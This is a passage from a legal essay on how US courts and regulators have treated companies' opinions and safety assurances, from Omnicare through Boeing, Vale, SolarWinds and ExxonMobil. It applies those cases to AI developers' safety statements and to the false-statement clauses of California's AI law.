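Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that Omnicare's sentences contained no untrue statement of fact, but he thought the Court should not have discussed omissions, because neither lower court had ruled on the issue. In its petition, Omnicare had asked only whether investors could plead that an opinion was "untrue" merely by alleging that it was objectively wrong.

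According to Thomas, the funds did not set out the theory that the majority adopted until their main brief to the Supreme Court, and did not point to a specific allegation that might support it until oral argument. He noted that the appeals courts had been reluctant to adopt the theory, and thought it depended so heavily on context that the Court should have waited for a case with more developed facts. Kagan herself had told courts to look at the whole document, even if it might seem sensible in the abstract that an opinion about legal compliance implies that the company got legal advice.

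Kagan replied that the complaint did contain a separate omissions claim, that both sides and the federal government had fully argued the issue, and that Omnicare had never objected. This reasonably answers Thomas's procedural criticism, but he was right that the Court had few facts to work with. The examples of the missing lawyer, the junior lawyer and the televisions are all hypothetical, and the justices did not apply the test to any real company's inquiry, including Omnicare's.

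### What happened to the case

The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the Sixth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to be decided under the new test. The lower court had to determine whether the funds had properly alleged that Omnicare left out its attorney's warning, or a similar fact, and whether a reasonable investor would have considered that fact important. It then had to decide whether the omission made the company's opinions misleading, given the attorney's expertise, the other legal information Omnicare had, and the caveats in the registration statement.

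In Omnicare's favor, investors knew from the caveats that regulators disliked some rebates and that the company's view of the law might not prevail. The attorney's warning also concerned only one contract, while Omnicare had expressed an opinion about its business as a whole. But investors could not infer from regulators' concerns about the industry that the company's own attorney had concerns about one of its contracts.

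The district court let the funds file an amended complaint in October 2015, and Omnicare asked it to dismiss the case that December, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2016), part of a quarterly report by CVS Health, which had bought Omnicare by then. In March 2016, Omnicare argued that the complaint could not meet the Supreme Court's demanding standard, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Indiana State District Council of Laborers and Hod Carriers Pension and Welfare*. The next quarter's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2016) reports that Omnicare answered the complaint in October and the two sides began exchanging evidence, so at least part of the funds' case had evidently survived.

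Omnicare then agreed to settle for $20 million, and a federal court in Kentucky gave the agreement preliminary approval on March 21, 2019 (LaSusa, 2019, *Omnicare's $20M Settlement With Investors Gets Initial OK*). The suit was by then 13 years old, and no jury had decided whether the two sentences misled anyone.

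## How courts have applied Omnicare since 2015

The justices had not applied their test to any company's actual inquiry, so other courts had to show what it meant in practice. Most of the cases those courts heard were fraud suits under Rule 10b-5 rather than Section 11 claims like *Omnicare*, because Section 11 covers only registration statements and companies tell investors much more in quarterly reports, press releases and calls with analysts. Under Rule 10b-5, investors must also prove that the speaker was at fault.

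### From registration statements to fraud claims

The SEC issued Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Paragraph (b) closely resembles Section 11 and forbids both untrue statements and misleading omissions. But investors suing under it must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive them or was at least reckless. Since 1995, Congress has required their complaints to allege particular facts that support a strong inference of scienter.

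In *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that *Omnicare* also governs opinions in fraud cases, because the fraud provision is worded similarly to the one in *Omnicare*. Align, which makes Invisalign dental aligners, had bought a scanner company called Cadent in 2011 for about $190 million. It recorded much of the price as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. A company must write goodwill down if the business turns out to be worth less than its books show. Align kept reporting that no write-down was needed, then changed its position in late 2012. A pension fund alleged that Align had ignored warning signs, including falling sales and evidence that Cadent had inflated its revenue before the purchase by pushing excess stock onto customers.

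The Ninth Circuit treated Align's goodwill assessments as opinions because the value of a business unit depends on forecasts and assumptions. The fund that sued Align lost because it did not know which assumptions Align had actually used, so it could not show that Align's managers disbelieved their own valuation. It also had not alleged enough to suggest scienter. The court abandoned its older rule that investors could prove an opinion false merely by showing that it had no reasonable basis. Investors must now treat a missing basis as an omission and identify what the company failed to investigate or already knew.

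The scienter requirement protects careless speakers. The managers in the earlier example sincerely think that one lawyer's afternoon of skimming is enough for them to call their contracts lawful. If they do so on a call with analysts instead of in a registration statement, investors also have to show that the managers knew they were misleading people or recklessly ignored the danger. Their sincerity therefore gives them a defense they wouldn't have under Section 11, even if listeners expect as much work behind the opinion as readers of a registration statement would.

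### A 90 percent chance of approval

The drug cases are closer to AI evaluations because a company interprets its own tests and an outside expert body has doubts about the method. The first important one is the Second Circuit's *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig., AG Funds, L.P. v. Sanofi* (2016), usually called *Tongue v. Sanofi*.

Lemtrada treats multiple sclerosis. Patients take it in two annual courses but take the traditional drugs daily or weekly, so patients in a trial would soon work out which one they were getting. Lemtrada's developer, Genzyme, therefore ran single-blind trials, in which the patients knew which drug they were taking but the people rating their condition did not. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers double-blind trials, in which neither group knows, because patients who know what they are taking may report different results.

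FDA officials raised this problem for years. In 2002, they told an earlier owner of the drug that its early trials would not provide substantial support for an application. In 2007, they "strongly" recommended a different design, but said they might accept Genzyme's if the results showed "an extremely large effect". In March 2010, they warned that the lack of blinding would cause "serious difficulties in interpreting the results", and in 2011 they called it a major concern. But they allowed Genzyme to enroll patients in single-blind Phase III trials, the final stage before a company applies for approval.

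The French drug company Sanofi wanted to buy Genzyme, but the two could not agree on the value of Genzyme's drug Lemtrada. Sanofi eventually agreed to pay Genzyme's shareholders $74 a share plus a contingent value right, a tradable security that would pay $1 if the FDA approved Lemtrada for multiple sclerosis by March 31, 2014, and more if sales reached certain levels. In a March 2011 filing that became part of the offering documents, Genzyme put the probability of meeting that deadline at 90 percent. Investors were not told about the FDA's criticism.

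They learned of it on November 8, 2013, when the FDA published briefing materials for a hearing. Two of the three FDA reviewers thought the trials could not establish that the drug worked. The security's price fell from $2.00 to $0.77, and then to $0.32 after Sanofi announced in December that the FDA had rejected the application. The FDA approved Lemtrada in November 2014 without new Phase III trials, but too late to trigger the $1 payment.

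Some investors sued for fraud, and a group of funds also sued under Section 11. The trial judge dismissed both complaints in January 2015 under the rule from *Fait*, which required investors to show that the company did not believe its own opinion. The Supreme Court decided *Omnicare* two months later. On appeal, the Second Circuit accepted that *Omnicare* had changed the law but upheld both dismissals. It found nothing misleading in the opinions, so it did not have to consider intent.

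The court reasoned mainly that the FDA's comments did not conflict with the company's optimism. Officials had said that a very large effect could make up for the weak design, and nobody disputed that Lemtrada's effect was large. The company knew a fact that counted against its forecast, but *Omnicare* does not require companies to disclose every such fact. The investors' lawyer proposed requiring companies to disclose any risk beyond the normal risks of drug approval. The judges rejected this because it would create a duty to disclose regardless of what the company had said. They added that the complaints never alleged that such criticism was unusual in the industry.

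The court also described the investors as sophisticated. Such investors would know that drug companies and the FDA continually discuss trial design and often disagree, and could be expected to know that the FDA had publicly recommended double-blind trials since 1998. Genzyme had disclosed that its trials were single-blind, and the offering documents contained many caveats about the projections. The court conceded that a layperson might have misread the statements "as evincing assurance of success", but said these investors could "claim no such ignorance".

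The court's assumption that the investors were sophisticated is open to question. *Applying Omnicare*, by the law firm Hunton, notes that the court didn't explain it. Some of the investors were funds, but every Genzyme shareholder received the security, and anyone could buy it on the NASDAQ exchange. The assumption matters a good deal if courts extend the case to AI, because many readers of a system card are laypeople who don't know how developers and outside evaluators usually argue about test design.

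The finding of no conflict is stronger, but it depends partly on hindsight. When Genzyme published its estimate, it had promising Phase II results but was still waiting for Phase III results, so it did not yet know whether it would meet the FDA's condition of an extremely large effect. A reader who knew about that condition might well have thought 90 percent was reasonable, but would have understood that the estimate depended on results Genzyme did not yet have.

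The court also didn't examine how Genzyme had arrived at 90 percent, although Kagan had suggested that investors expect more work behind a precise figure. The investors in *Sanofi* focused on the undisclosed criticism rather than the calculation. If they could have alleged that an executive made the number up, they would probably have had a better case.

Other statements in the case were much vaguer. Sanofi's chief executive told analysts he was feeling "pretty, pretty relaxed" about the company's drugs in development, and the Second Circuit doubted that this remark conveyed anything about how he had formed his view. He had also called the trial data "nothing short of stunning". The court treated the challenge to that statement as a dispute over how to interpret the data. As long as Sanofi had conducted a meaningful inquiry and held the view, the FDA's disagreement did not make the statement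 misleading. The court also noted that Sanofi was selling the drug worldwide and that at least 30 countries had approved it by early 2014, so praise for its effectiveness did not imply that the FDA was satisfied.

### When a company cites its evidence

Investors did better in *Abramson v. NewLink Genetics* (2020), also in the Second Circuit. NewLink was testing a treatment for pancreatic cancer on patients who had undergone surgery to remove their tumors. One of its executives told investors that the major studies of such patients had all found typical survival of around 20 months or less, which made the drug's early results look impressive. But the investors pointed to published studies the executive had not mentioned, in which patients had lived longer without the drug. In 2016, NewLink announced that patients who received the drug in its Phase III trial had lived no longer than those who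 did not.

The Second Circuit treated the company's more general enthusiasm as puffery, meaning praise too vague for investors to rely on, but it revived the claim about survival rates. Summarizing a scientific literature takes some judgment about which studies count as major, but the summary also contains an embedded fact about what those studies found, which a court can check by reading them. The contrary studies were already in print, much as the FDA's preference for double-blind trials was public in *Sanofi*. The judges still did not dismiss the claim on the ground that investors should have known the cancer research themselves.

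The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016), a fraud case. A study had found tumors in rats given the weight-loss drug Arena was developing. The company thought the cause did not apply to humans, but the FDA was concerned enough to ask for more research and regular updates. Meanwhile, Arena's executives told investors they were confident of approval and cited the animal studies among their reasons. The court held that Arena could have expressed confidence without discussing those studies, but that once it used them to reassure investors, it had to disclose the rat study that troubled the FDA.

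Arena's managers, like Genzyme's, expressed optimism about a drug without disclosing a regulator's concerns. But Arena had also told investors what kind of evidence supported its optimism, and the undisclosed fact was a bad result of exactly that kind. Two AI developers might differ in the same way if each had a test that found a dangerous capability, but one wrote only "we believe the risk is low" and the other added "because our tests found no dangerous capability." The second developer gives readers more to check and takes on more legal risk by doing so.

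### Studies that met a scientific standard

*In re Philip Morris International* (2023) concerned IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, which the company marketed as a safer alternative to cigarettes. The company told investors that its studies followed Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for trials on people, and that the results supported its claims about the product. Investors sued for fraud after news reports described shortcomings in the training of some of the researchers who ran the trials. They argued that the company had concealed these problems and overstated what its data showed. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case.

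Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Addresses Two Questions of First Impression on Falsity* explains that the Second Circuit had not previously decided how to classify a claim that research complied with a published standard. The court held that such a claim is an opinion if the company makes it in "general and inherently subjective terms". For example, Good Clinical Practice requires trials to be scientifically sound and staff to be qualified by education, training and experience. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a trial met those requirements. The compliance claim counts as an opinion even if the company does not write "we believe", according to Cooley's *Second Circuit Highlights Difficulty in Pleading Fraud Claims* (2024).

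This is probably the closest an appeals court has come to ruling on a statement like "We followed our safety framework." Like Good Clinical Practice, a framework that calls for "adequate" safeguards leaves much to judgment, so a developer could argue that its general claim of compliance is also an opinion. The argument would be weaker for a specific claim, such as that an outside laboratory had tested a model before release, because a judge could decide from the record whether it was true.

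But classifying a statement as an opinion should not end the case. Cooley describes general claims of compliance as "inactionable", which goes further than *Omnicare*. If nobody at a company had checked whether its trials met the standard, a sincere statement that they did could still mislead investors who assumed someone had. The investors in *Philip Morris* had evidence of flaws in particular trials, which is different from evidence that the company had no basis for its overall view.

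The court's second new holding was that a company's interpretation of its data is reasonable as a matter of law if the FDA ultimately endorses it, so investors cannot argue otherwise. In 2020, the FDA had allowed Philip Morris to advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, though not that it reduces the risk of disease. Cooley reports that a company without the regulator's agreement is still protected if it actually held its view and conducted a meaningful inquiry.

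The rule about endorsement is convenient for judges, who would rather not settle scientific disputes. It also makes some sense, since an interpretation that the FDA's experts accept can hardly be absurd. But their acceptance is weak evidence of how much work the company had done when it spoke. An executive could announce a conclusion after glancing at a summary, and the regulator could reach the same conclusion years later after a thorough review. On the basis reading, the executive misled investors who expected a serious analysis, even though the conclusion was sound. Kagan had refused to let investors win just by showing that an opinion turned out to be wrong, and it is not obvious why the outcome should decide the case when it favors the company.

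### When a company says nothing

In *Macquarie*, unlike the earlier cases, the investors' main complaint was that the company had said nothing about the subject in dispute. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and a regulation known as IMO 2020 was about to limit sulfur in ship fuel, which threatened demand for that oil. An SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to report known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect their business, but Macquarie did not discuss the regulation. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5 after the subsidiary lost business and Macquarie's shares fell. The Second Circuit allowed the claim, reasoning that a violation of Item 303 could be enough by itself to support it.

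In April 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a company that fails to disclose required information is liable to investors under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes one of its actual statements misleading. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the justices contrasted the rule with Section 11, which separately covers omissions of facts that a registration statement must contain. The rule has no equivalent wording. The Court's syllabus, or official summary, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* adds that the SEC can still punish violations of Item 303, and that investors can still sue when such a violation produces a half-truth.

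The decision leaves claims like those in *Omnicare* intact, because they challenge something the company said. But it gives companies more reason to stay silent. If Macquarie had written that it believed the new regulation would do little harm, investors could have asked what it knew and whether anyone had studied the question. Because it didn't mention the regulation, investors could not pursue that inquiry in a private suit under paragraph (b) unless the omission made something else it had said misleading.

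*Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019) had already described this problem in lawsuits that follow corporate catastrophes. Investors typically claim that the company knew of the danger and hid it, but fraud law does not require a company to disclose such a danger until it has said enough about that kind of risk to raise the subject. A company that never mentions explosions may therefore be safer from a fraud suit than one that describes its precautions against them but leaves out a failed inspection. Langevoort, a law professor, objected that this rule reduces duty to "wordplay", because the outcome depends more on the company's phrasing than on the seriousness of the danger.

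### Whether companies investigate more

A company can respond to *Omnicare* by doing more work before it gives an opinion, by qualifying the opinion, or by leaving it out. Lawyers commenting soon after the decision paid particular attention to the last two options, which are easier. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court's Omnicare Decision Muddies Section 11 Opinion Liability Standards* (2015) called the new standard "amorphous" and predicted erratic results. It expected companies to become more cautious about including unnecessary opinions and advised them to carefully qualify any they kept.

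Some advice did concern the inquiry itself. Haynes Boone's *Omnicare Supreme Court Sets Liability Tests for Issuers' Statements of Opinion* suggested that before filing, a company should consider how to record the way it resolved any internal disagreement about an opinion. In Kagan's example of the doubting junior lawyer, such a record could help the company by showing that the senior lawyers had considered the objection. It could also hurt a company if it showed that managers had overruled the only person who understood the problem.

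In *We Believe*, the law professors Sale and Langevoort (2016) argued that boards of directors should take greater responsibility for what their companies disclose, particularly about compliance with the law, as part of their wider duty to oversee risk. In their view, securities law can be "information-forcing", because a board that has to stand behind the sentence "we believe we comply" needs to find out whether the company does, and may discover problems that it can then fix. Sale (2019) developed the idea further in *Disclosure's Purpose*, with case studies on omissions and candor and on directors' role as gatekeepers.

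This argument is about what boards should do, and it does not show that they changed their behavior after 2015. Measuring that would require comparing companies' reviews from before and after the decision, which outsiders seldom see. Lawsuits also provide little information about these reviews when judges dismiss a case at the outset, as they did in *Align*, *Sanofi* and *Philip Morris*. The investors in those cases never got to question managers under oath about how they had formed their opinions.

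The incentive that Sale and Langevoort describe still applies to a company that has to speak or gains a lot by speaking. Genzyme could hardly have persuaded its shareholders to accept a security tied to Lemtrada's approval without saying how likely approval was. A company with less to gain can be vaguer, which commits it to less and requires less work. *Omnicare* therefore seems most likely to improve the inquiry behind an opinion when investors demand, or another law requires, a specific answer.

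## Cases about statements that a product or site was safe

Investors are especially likely to demand a specific answer about whether a company's product is safe after an accident. Boeing faced that demand twice, after crashes in 2018 and 2019. The mining company Vale, the software company SolarWinds and the oil company ExxonMobil also vouched publicly for their safety or their handling of risk, and government lawyers later accused each of them of misleading people.

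These disputes ended at different stages, which affects how much they prove. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it assumes they are true for the purpose of that ruling. When the SEC settles a case through its own order, it publishes findings, but the company usually neither admits nor denies them and no judge hears the evidence. Only ExxonMobil's case went to trial, and ExxonMobil won.

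### Boeing after two crashes

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. Attention turned to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. A month later, Boeing said in a press release that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved the text.

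The SEC (2022) found that by then, an internal safety review had concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", and that Boeing had begun to redesign it. Boeing mentioned neither fact, but it did repeat parts of an Indonesian government report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance had contributed to the crash.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from two MAX crashes to 346, and regulators grounded the fleet. About six weeks later, Boeing's CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that "there was no surprise or gap" that had slipped through certification. He added that Boeing had "gone back and confirmed again" that it followed its usual steps for designing and certifying safe planes. The SEC found that he knew of information that called parts of the MCAS certification into question.

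In September 2022, the SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had been negligent, a lesser fault than intending to deceive. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

Of the two statements, the press release is closer to a risk judgment. Boeing did not write "we believe", but there is no agreed way to compare one plane's safety with that of every other plane in history. The SEC compared the assurance with what Boeing's own reviewers had concluded, so it did not have to show that some other plane was safer. Lord Justice Bowen had similarly compared the praise of a "most desirable tenant" with the tenant's rent record.

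Muilenburg's later statement contained an embedded factual claim, that Boeing had gone back and checked. A developer makes a similar statement when it says that it followed its safety framework and that someone reviewed whether it had.

Investors had more difficulty than the SEC in challenging Boeing's statements. Mississippi's public pension fund led a class action, *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. *Boeing Investors' Fraud Suit Limited To Ethiopian Air Reaction* (Wood, 2022) reports that in August 2022 the judge let the investors sue over certain statements Boeing made after the second crash but none it made before. A month later, the SEC penalized Boeing for the press release it had issued after the first crash. Different standards of fault may explain some of this difference, because the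 SEC needed only negligence while the investors had to allege facts strongly suggesting intent or recklessness.

The investors amended their complaint, and in September 2024 another judge held that they had adequately alleged that Boeing and Muilenburg knowingly made false statements about the plane's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing, Ex-CEO Unable to Escape Fraud Claims Related to 737 MAX* (2024). These included statements that "existing procedures" were enough for crews to deal with the problem.

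### Vale's certified dams

Vale, a Brazilian company that is one of the world's largest iron ore producers, stored mining waste behind dams. It assured investors in its sustainability reports that all these dams were "certified as stable", according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). On January 25, 2019, its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The disaster also cost Vale more than $4 billion in market value, according to the SEC's announcement of the charges, reproduced in a database at NYU.

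The SEC sued Vale in April 2022. It alleged that the company had known since at least 2003 that the Brumadinho dam was dangerously fragile, according to Cooley PubCo's *Sustainability reports not liability free* (2023). The SEC also alleged that Vale still obtained stability declarations between August 2016 and January 2019 by relying on unreliable data and concealing important information from the auditors who had to sign them, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges*. The NYU database reports that the SEC further accused Vale of removing auditors and firms that threatened its ability to obtain the declarations.

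Vale's claim was a statement of fact, and it may have been literally accurate, since the certificates existed. But most people who read that a dam is certified assume that an independent engineer examined honest data and was free to refuse certification. If the SEC was right, Vale had undermined the certificates and then used them to reassure investors, which made its claim a half-truth. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by writing that outside experts had reviewed its model, if it had withheld the worst results from them or dropped the experts who objected.

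Vale settled in March 2023, before any court decided whether the SEC was right. It agreed to pay a $25 million penalty plus $30.9 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) and interest. The total was about 1.4 percent of the lost market value that the SEC linked to the collapse. Vale neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023).

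### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

SolarWinds sells software that organizations use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020, the public learned that hackers, whom the U.S. government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates to one of the company's products. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates.

For several years, SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website, mainly for customers who wanted to know how it protected its systems. In it, the company said it followed specific practices, such as limiting employees' access to sensitive data to what their jobs required and enforcing the use of complex passwords.

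The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud in October 2023. It alleged that the company routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need, and that one password was "solarwinds123". It also quoted internal presentations, including one from 2018 in which Brown wrote that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state".

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case but let the claims about the Security Statement proceed. He held that the SEC had adequately alleged that the passages on access and passwords were false. Those allegations were enough to sustain the claims, so he did not need to rule separately on the statement's other topics, such as network monitoring. He also rejected the argument that the statement could not mislead investors because it was meant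 for customers. Anyone, including prospective investors, could read it on the company's website.

Here the SEC had little need for *Omnicare*'s reasoning about what an opinion implies, because whether a company restricts administrator rights is a fact that an investigator can check in its accounts and settings. Deciding whether exceptions are common enough to make a general claim false takes some judgment, but far less than deciding whether a company's security is "good".

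The case never reached trial. SolarWinds and Brown asked the judge to rule in their favor without one, but before the judge ruled, the parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The settlement was never completed, and on November 20 the SEC agreed to drop the case permanently. Neither defendant paid the agency anything. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. The 2024 ruling therefore shows what kind of allegation can survive a motion to dismiss, but not whether the Security Statement was false.

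### When safety talk is too vague

However, Engelmayer dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts. The company had spoken in general terms about its commitment to security, and he considered these remarks puffery.

Courts call a statement puffery when it is so general or promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Judges justify the rule by reasoning that a phrase such as "a culture of safety" has no definite meaning that evidence could contradict. They also reason that the phrase is immaterial because investors know companies praise themselves and discount the praise.

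Puffery differs from opinion. "We believe our contracts are lawful" is an opinion about a question that lawyers can investigate, and investors may expect that they did. "We are passionate about integrity" is puffery, which gives investors little reason to expect an investigation. If a judge decides that a sentence is puffery, a legal claim based on it fails before the judge considers what a reader would infer about the sentence's basis.

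Courts have also applied the rule to statements about risk management. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), investors sued the bank over its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The bank had called its risk management processes "highly disciplined". The Second Circuit held that such statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

Boeing has benefited from the rule too. In *College Retirement Equities Fund et al v. The Boeing Company et al* (2026), a separate suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, large investors brought claims covering the two crashes and an accident on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. They had challenged 89 statements in their earlier complaint. According to a summary on Mondaq, the judge found the vast majority of these too vague, immaterial or mere puffery, including general statements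 about the plane's safety and the company's core values. The judge let the claims about one set of alleged misstatements proceed and permanently dismissed the rest.

It is hard to tell a boast from a factual claim by the words alone. "As safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" would be an ordinary boast in an advertisement. Boeing used it a month after a fatal crash, when people wanted to know whether the plane had a defect and the company had an internal finding on that question. The SEC was right to read the sentence as an answer to that question, but Boeing settled, so no judge reviewed the SEC's reading.

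Some courts consider what the speaker knew. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), executives of the clothing retailer AnnTaylor had described its inventory as "in good shape" while allegedly knowing it was full of old, unsellable stock. The Second Circuit let investors sue, although the phrase is no more precise than many that courts have called puffery.

The rule sensibly keeps investors from turning any accident into a fraud suit by quoting a slogan, since almost every company says it cares about safety. But it also protects companies that deliberately keep their assurances vague. Judges usually apply it by asking what a reasonable investor would think, without evidence of what investors actually thought. Applying the rule to public safety statements may call for more caution, because some readers are laypeople who want to know whether they are in danger and are not used to discounting corporate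 language.

### How ExxonMobil said it priced climate risk

New York's case against ExxonMobil concerned the company's published account of how it managed a long-term risk. In 2013, shareholders pressed ExxonMobil to explain how it was preparing for laws that would restrict greenhouse gas emissions. Some withdrew two formal proposals after the company agreed to publish more information, and it released two reports on March 31, 2014.

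ExxonMobil used two different figures for the cost of emissions:

- The "proxy cost of carbon" represented all the climate policies governments might adopt. The company used it to forecast worldwide demand for energy, and therefore oil and gas prices. In developed countries, it approached $60 a ton by 2030 and $80 by 2040.
- The "GHG cost", short for greenhouse gas cost, was what a particular project might have to pay for its own emissions under local rules.

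ExxonMobil published proxy costs for 2030 and 2040 but did not publish its GHG costs. It wrote only that its business segments had to include GHG costs "where appropriate" when they sought funding. In an internal guide, the company gave planners default figures, which were generally lower than the proxy costs, and told them to use better local information if they had it. For projects in Alberta, Canada, planners used the province's existing law, which taxed only part of a project's emissions, at rates below the guide's.

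The state's attorney general sued in 2018, arguing that ExxonMobil had led the public to believe it applied the published proxy costs to its projects. A lawyer for the state said in closing arguments that "Exxon applied much lower costs or no costs at all", as quoted in PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks*.

The state relied on the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, and on section 63(12) of its Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud in business. Under these laws, the attorney general had to prove that ExxonMobil made a misleading statement or omission that was material, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on what it wrote. At the end of the trial, the state withdrew two other fraud claims, which required proof of intent and reliance.

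After a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses, Ostrager (2019), in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, rejected all of the state's remaining claims and held that the reports were not misleading. ExxonMobil had described two separate costs, and readers could tell from the words "where appropriate" that it would use judgment in applying one of them. The judge conceded that the company might have put the paragraph in bold type, but found the paragraph consistent with its other disclosures and its actual practice.

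Ostrager also held that any misstatement was immaterial. The state called no investor who claimed to have been misled. ExxonMobil's share price did not rise when the reports came out. The state's one market analyst, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, read them about a year later and did not recall learning anything new. Ostrager added that no reasonable investor would base a decision on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away for projects the company had not identified.

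The state's experts did not help its case. One looked for drops in the share price after news that exposed the supposed fraud, but the three events he chose were all reports of investigations or lawsuits, and only one was followed by a drop that was statistically significant at the usual level. A second expert estimated investors' losses at $460 million counting that event alone and $1.6 billion counting all three. Ostrager rejected both analyses. The second expert had also put the higher proxy costs into 27 of ExxonMobil's internal models, but he admitted he did not understand some of them. Even with his changes, the projects' average return in the models was 12.7 percent.

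Ostrager's finding on materiality is stronger than his finding that nobody could have been misled. In a footnote, he quotes a report in which Reed wrote that ExxonMobil placed a proxy cost on all its future developments, and he accepts that Reed apparently thought the company counted this cost as a project expense. This is roughly the mistake the state said readers would make. Ostrager did not think it should have affected Reed's overall view of the shares, and he may well be right. But whether the company counted the cost as an expense could have mattered to a reader who wanted to know how seriously ExxonMobil took climate policy and did not care about its share price.

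In a statement much closer to a risk judgment, ExxonMobil also wrote in the 2014 reports that, based on its "rigorous, comprehensive analysis", it was confident that none of its oil and gas reserves would become "stranded", meaning too costly or restricted to use. The state focused instead on how the company calculated the costs of its projects. This was easier to challenge because the state could use internal records to show which figures planners had used, while nobody could yet show whether the reserves would become stranded.

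New York's case against ExxonMobil shows that a state attorney general can take a company to trial over what it has published about how it manages risk, before any disaster and without alleging intent. Attorneys general will also enforce the new AI laws. But New York needed three and a half years of investigation and pretrial discovery, during which ExxonMobil produced millions of pages, and the state still failed to show that its reading of the company's statements was correct.

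### What exposed the gap

The claims against Vale and SolarWinds were mainly about checkable facts, such as how Vale got its certificates and who had administrator rights at SolarWinds. Boeing's first assurance was an evaluation, and the SEC challenged it by citing a contrary internal finding. New York's case against ExxonMobil was about a factual claim that involved a judgment, because the company promised to include a cost only "where appropriate".

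Disasters prompted three of the four cases, but did not by themselves show that the companies had misled anyone. In those cases, the government relied on records of what each company knew beforehand: Boeing's safety review, Vale's dealings with its auditors, and SolarWinds' internal presentations. In ExxonMobil's case, such records helped the defense because the internal guide listed the two costs separately, as the company said.

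Outsiders could not have found most of this evidence in the published statements. An investor could not tell from Vale's sustainability report that the company had removed inconvenient auditors, or from Boeing's press release that its engineers were redesigning MCAS. Government agencies, unlike most private investors, can demand internal documents before they sue. This gives regulators a large advantage in cases about the basis of a safety claim, but it also means the outcome depends on whether they choose to pursue the case, as the end of the SolarWinds case shows.

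## The false-statement clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws

The SEC and New York's attorney general relied mainly on laws that protect investors when they sued companies such as Boeing and ExxonMobil. The new AI laws protect the public, so a state can act on a misleading claim about catastrophic risk even if nobody traded shares because of it. California's law has been in force the longest, and New York's legislators later revised theirs to align with it.

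### Two bans and an exemption

In section 22757.12(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code, the California Legislature enacted two bans and a good-faith exemption:

- No developer above the computing threshold may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk.
- No large developer may make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with," its safety framework.
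- Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

The first ban covers risk judgments, and the second covers claims such as "we followed our framework". Neither mentions a particular document, so the law applies whether a chief executive says on a podcast that a model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon or writes it in a system card.

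The first ban covers only false statements about catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so a false statement about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would fall outside it. The definition could also cause problems for a developer that writes "this model poses no catastrophic risk". In the statutory sense, that sentence could be true of a model that could help someone kill 40 people, because the definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It could also be true of a model that provides dangerous information people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. Most readers would not guess either exclusion, so the sentence might be accurate in the statute's terms and still mislead them.

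### What a violation costs

Section 22757.15 in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

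The act has no rule for counting violations. If a developer repeats one misleading sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview, the state might treat that as one violation or three.

The first ban also binds smaller developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones. A company with revenues of $300 million that has trained a model above the computing threshold would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk, but it would owe no penalty under this section.

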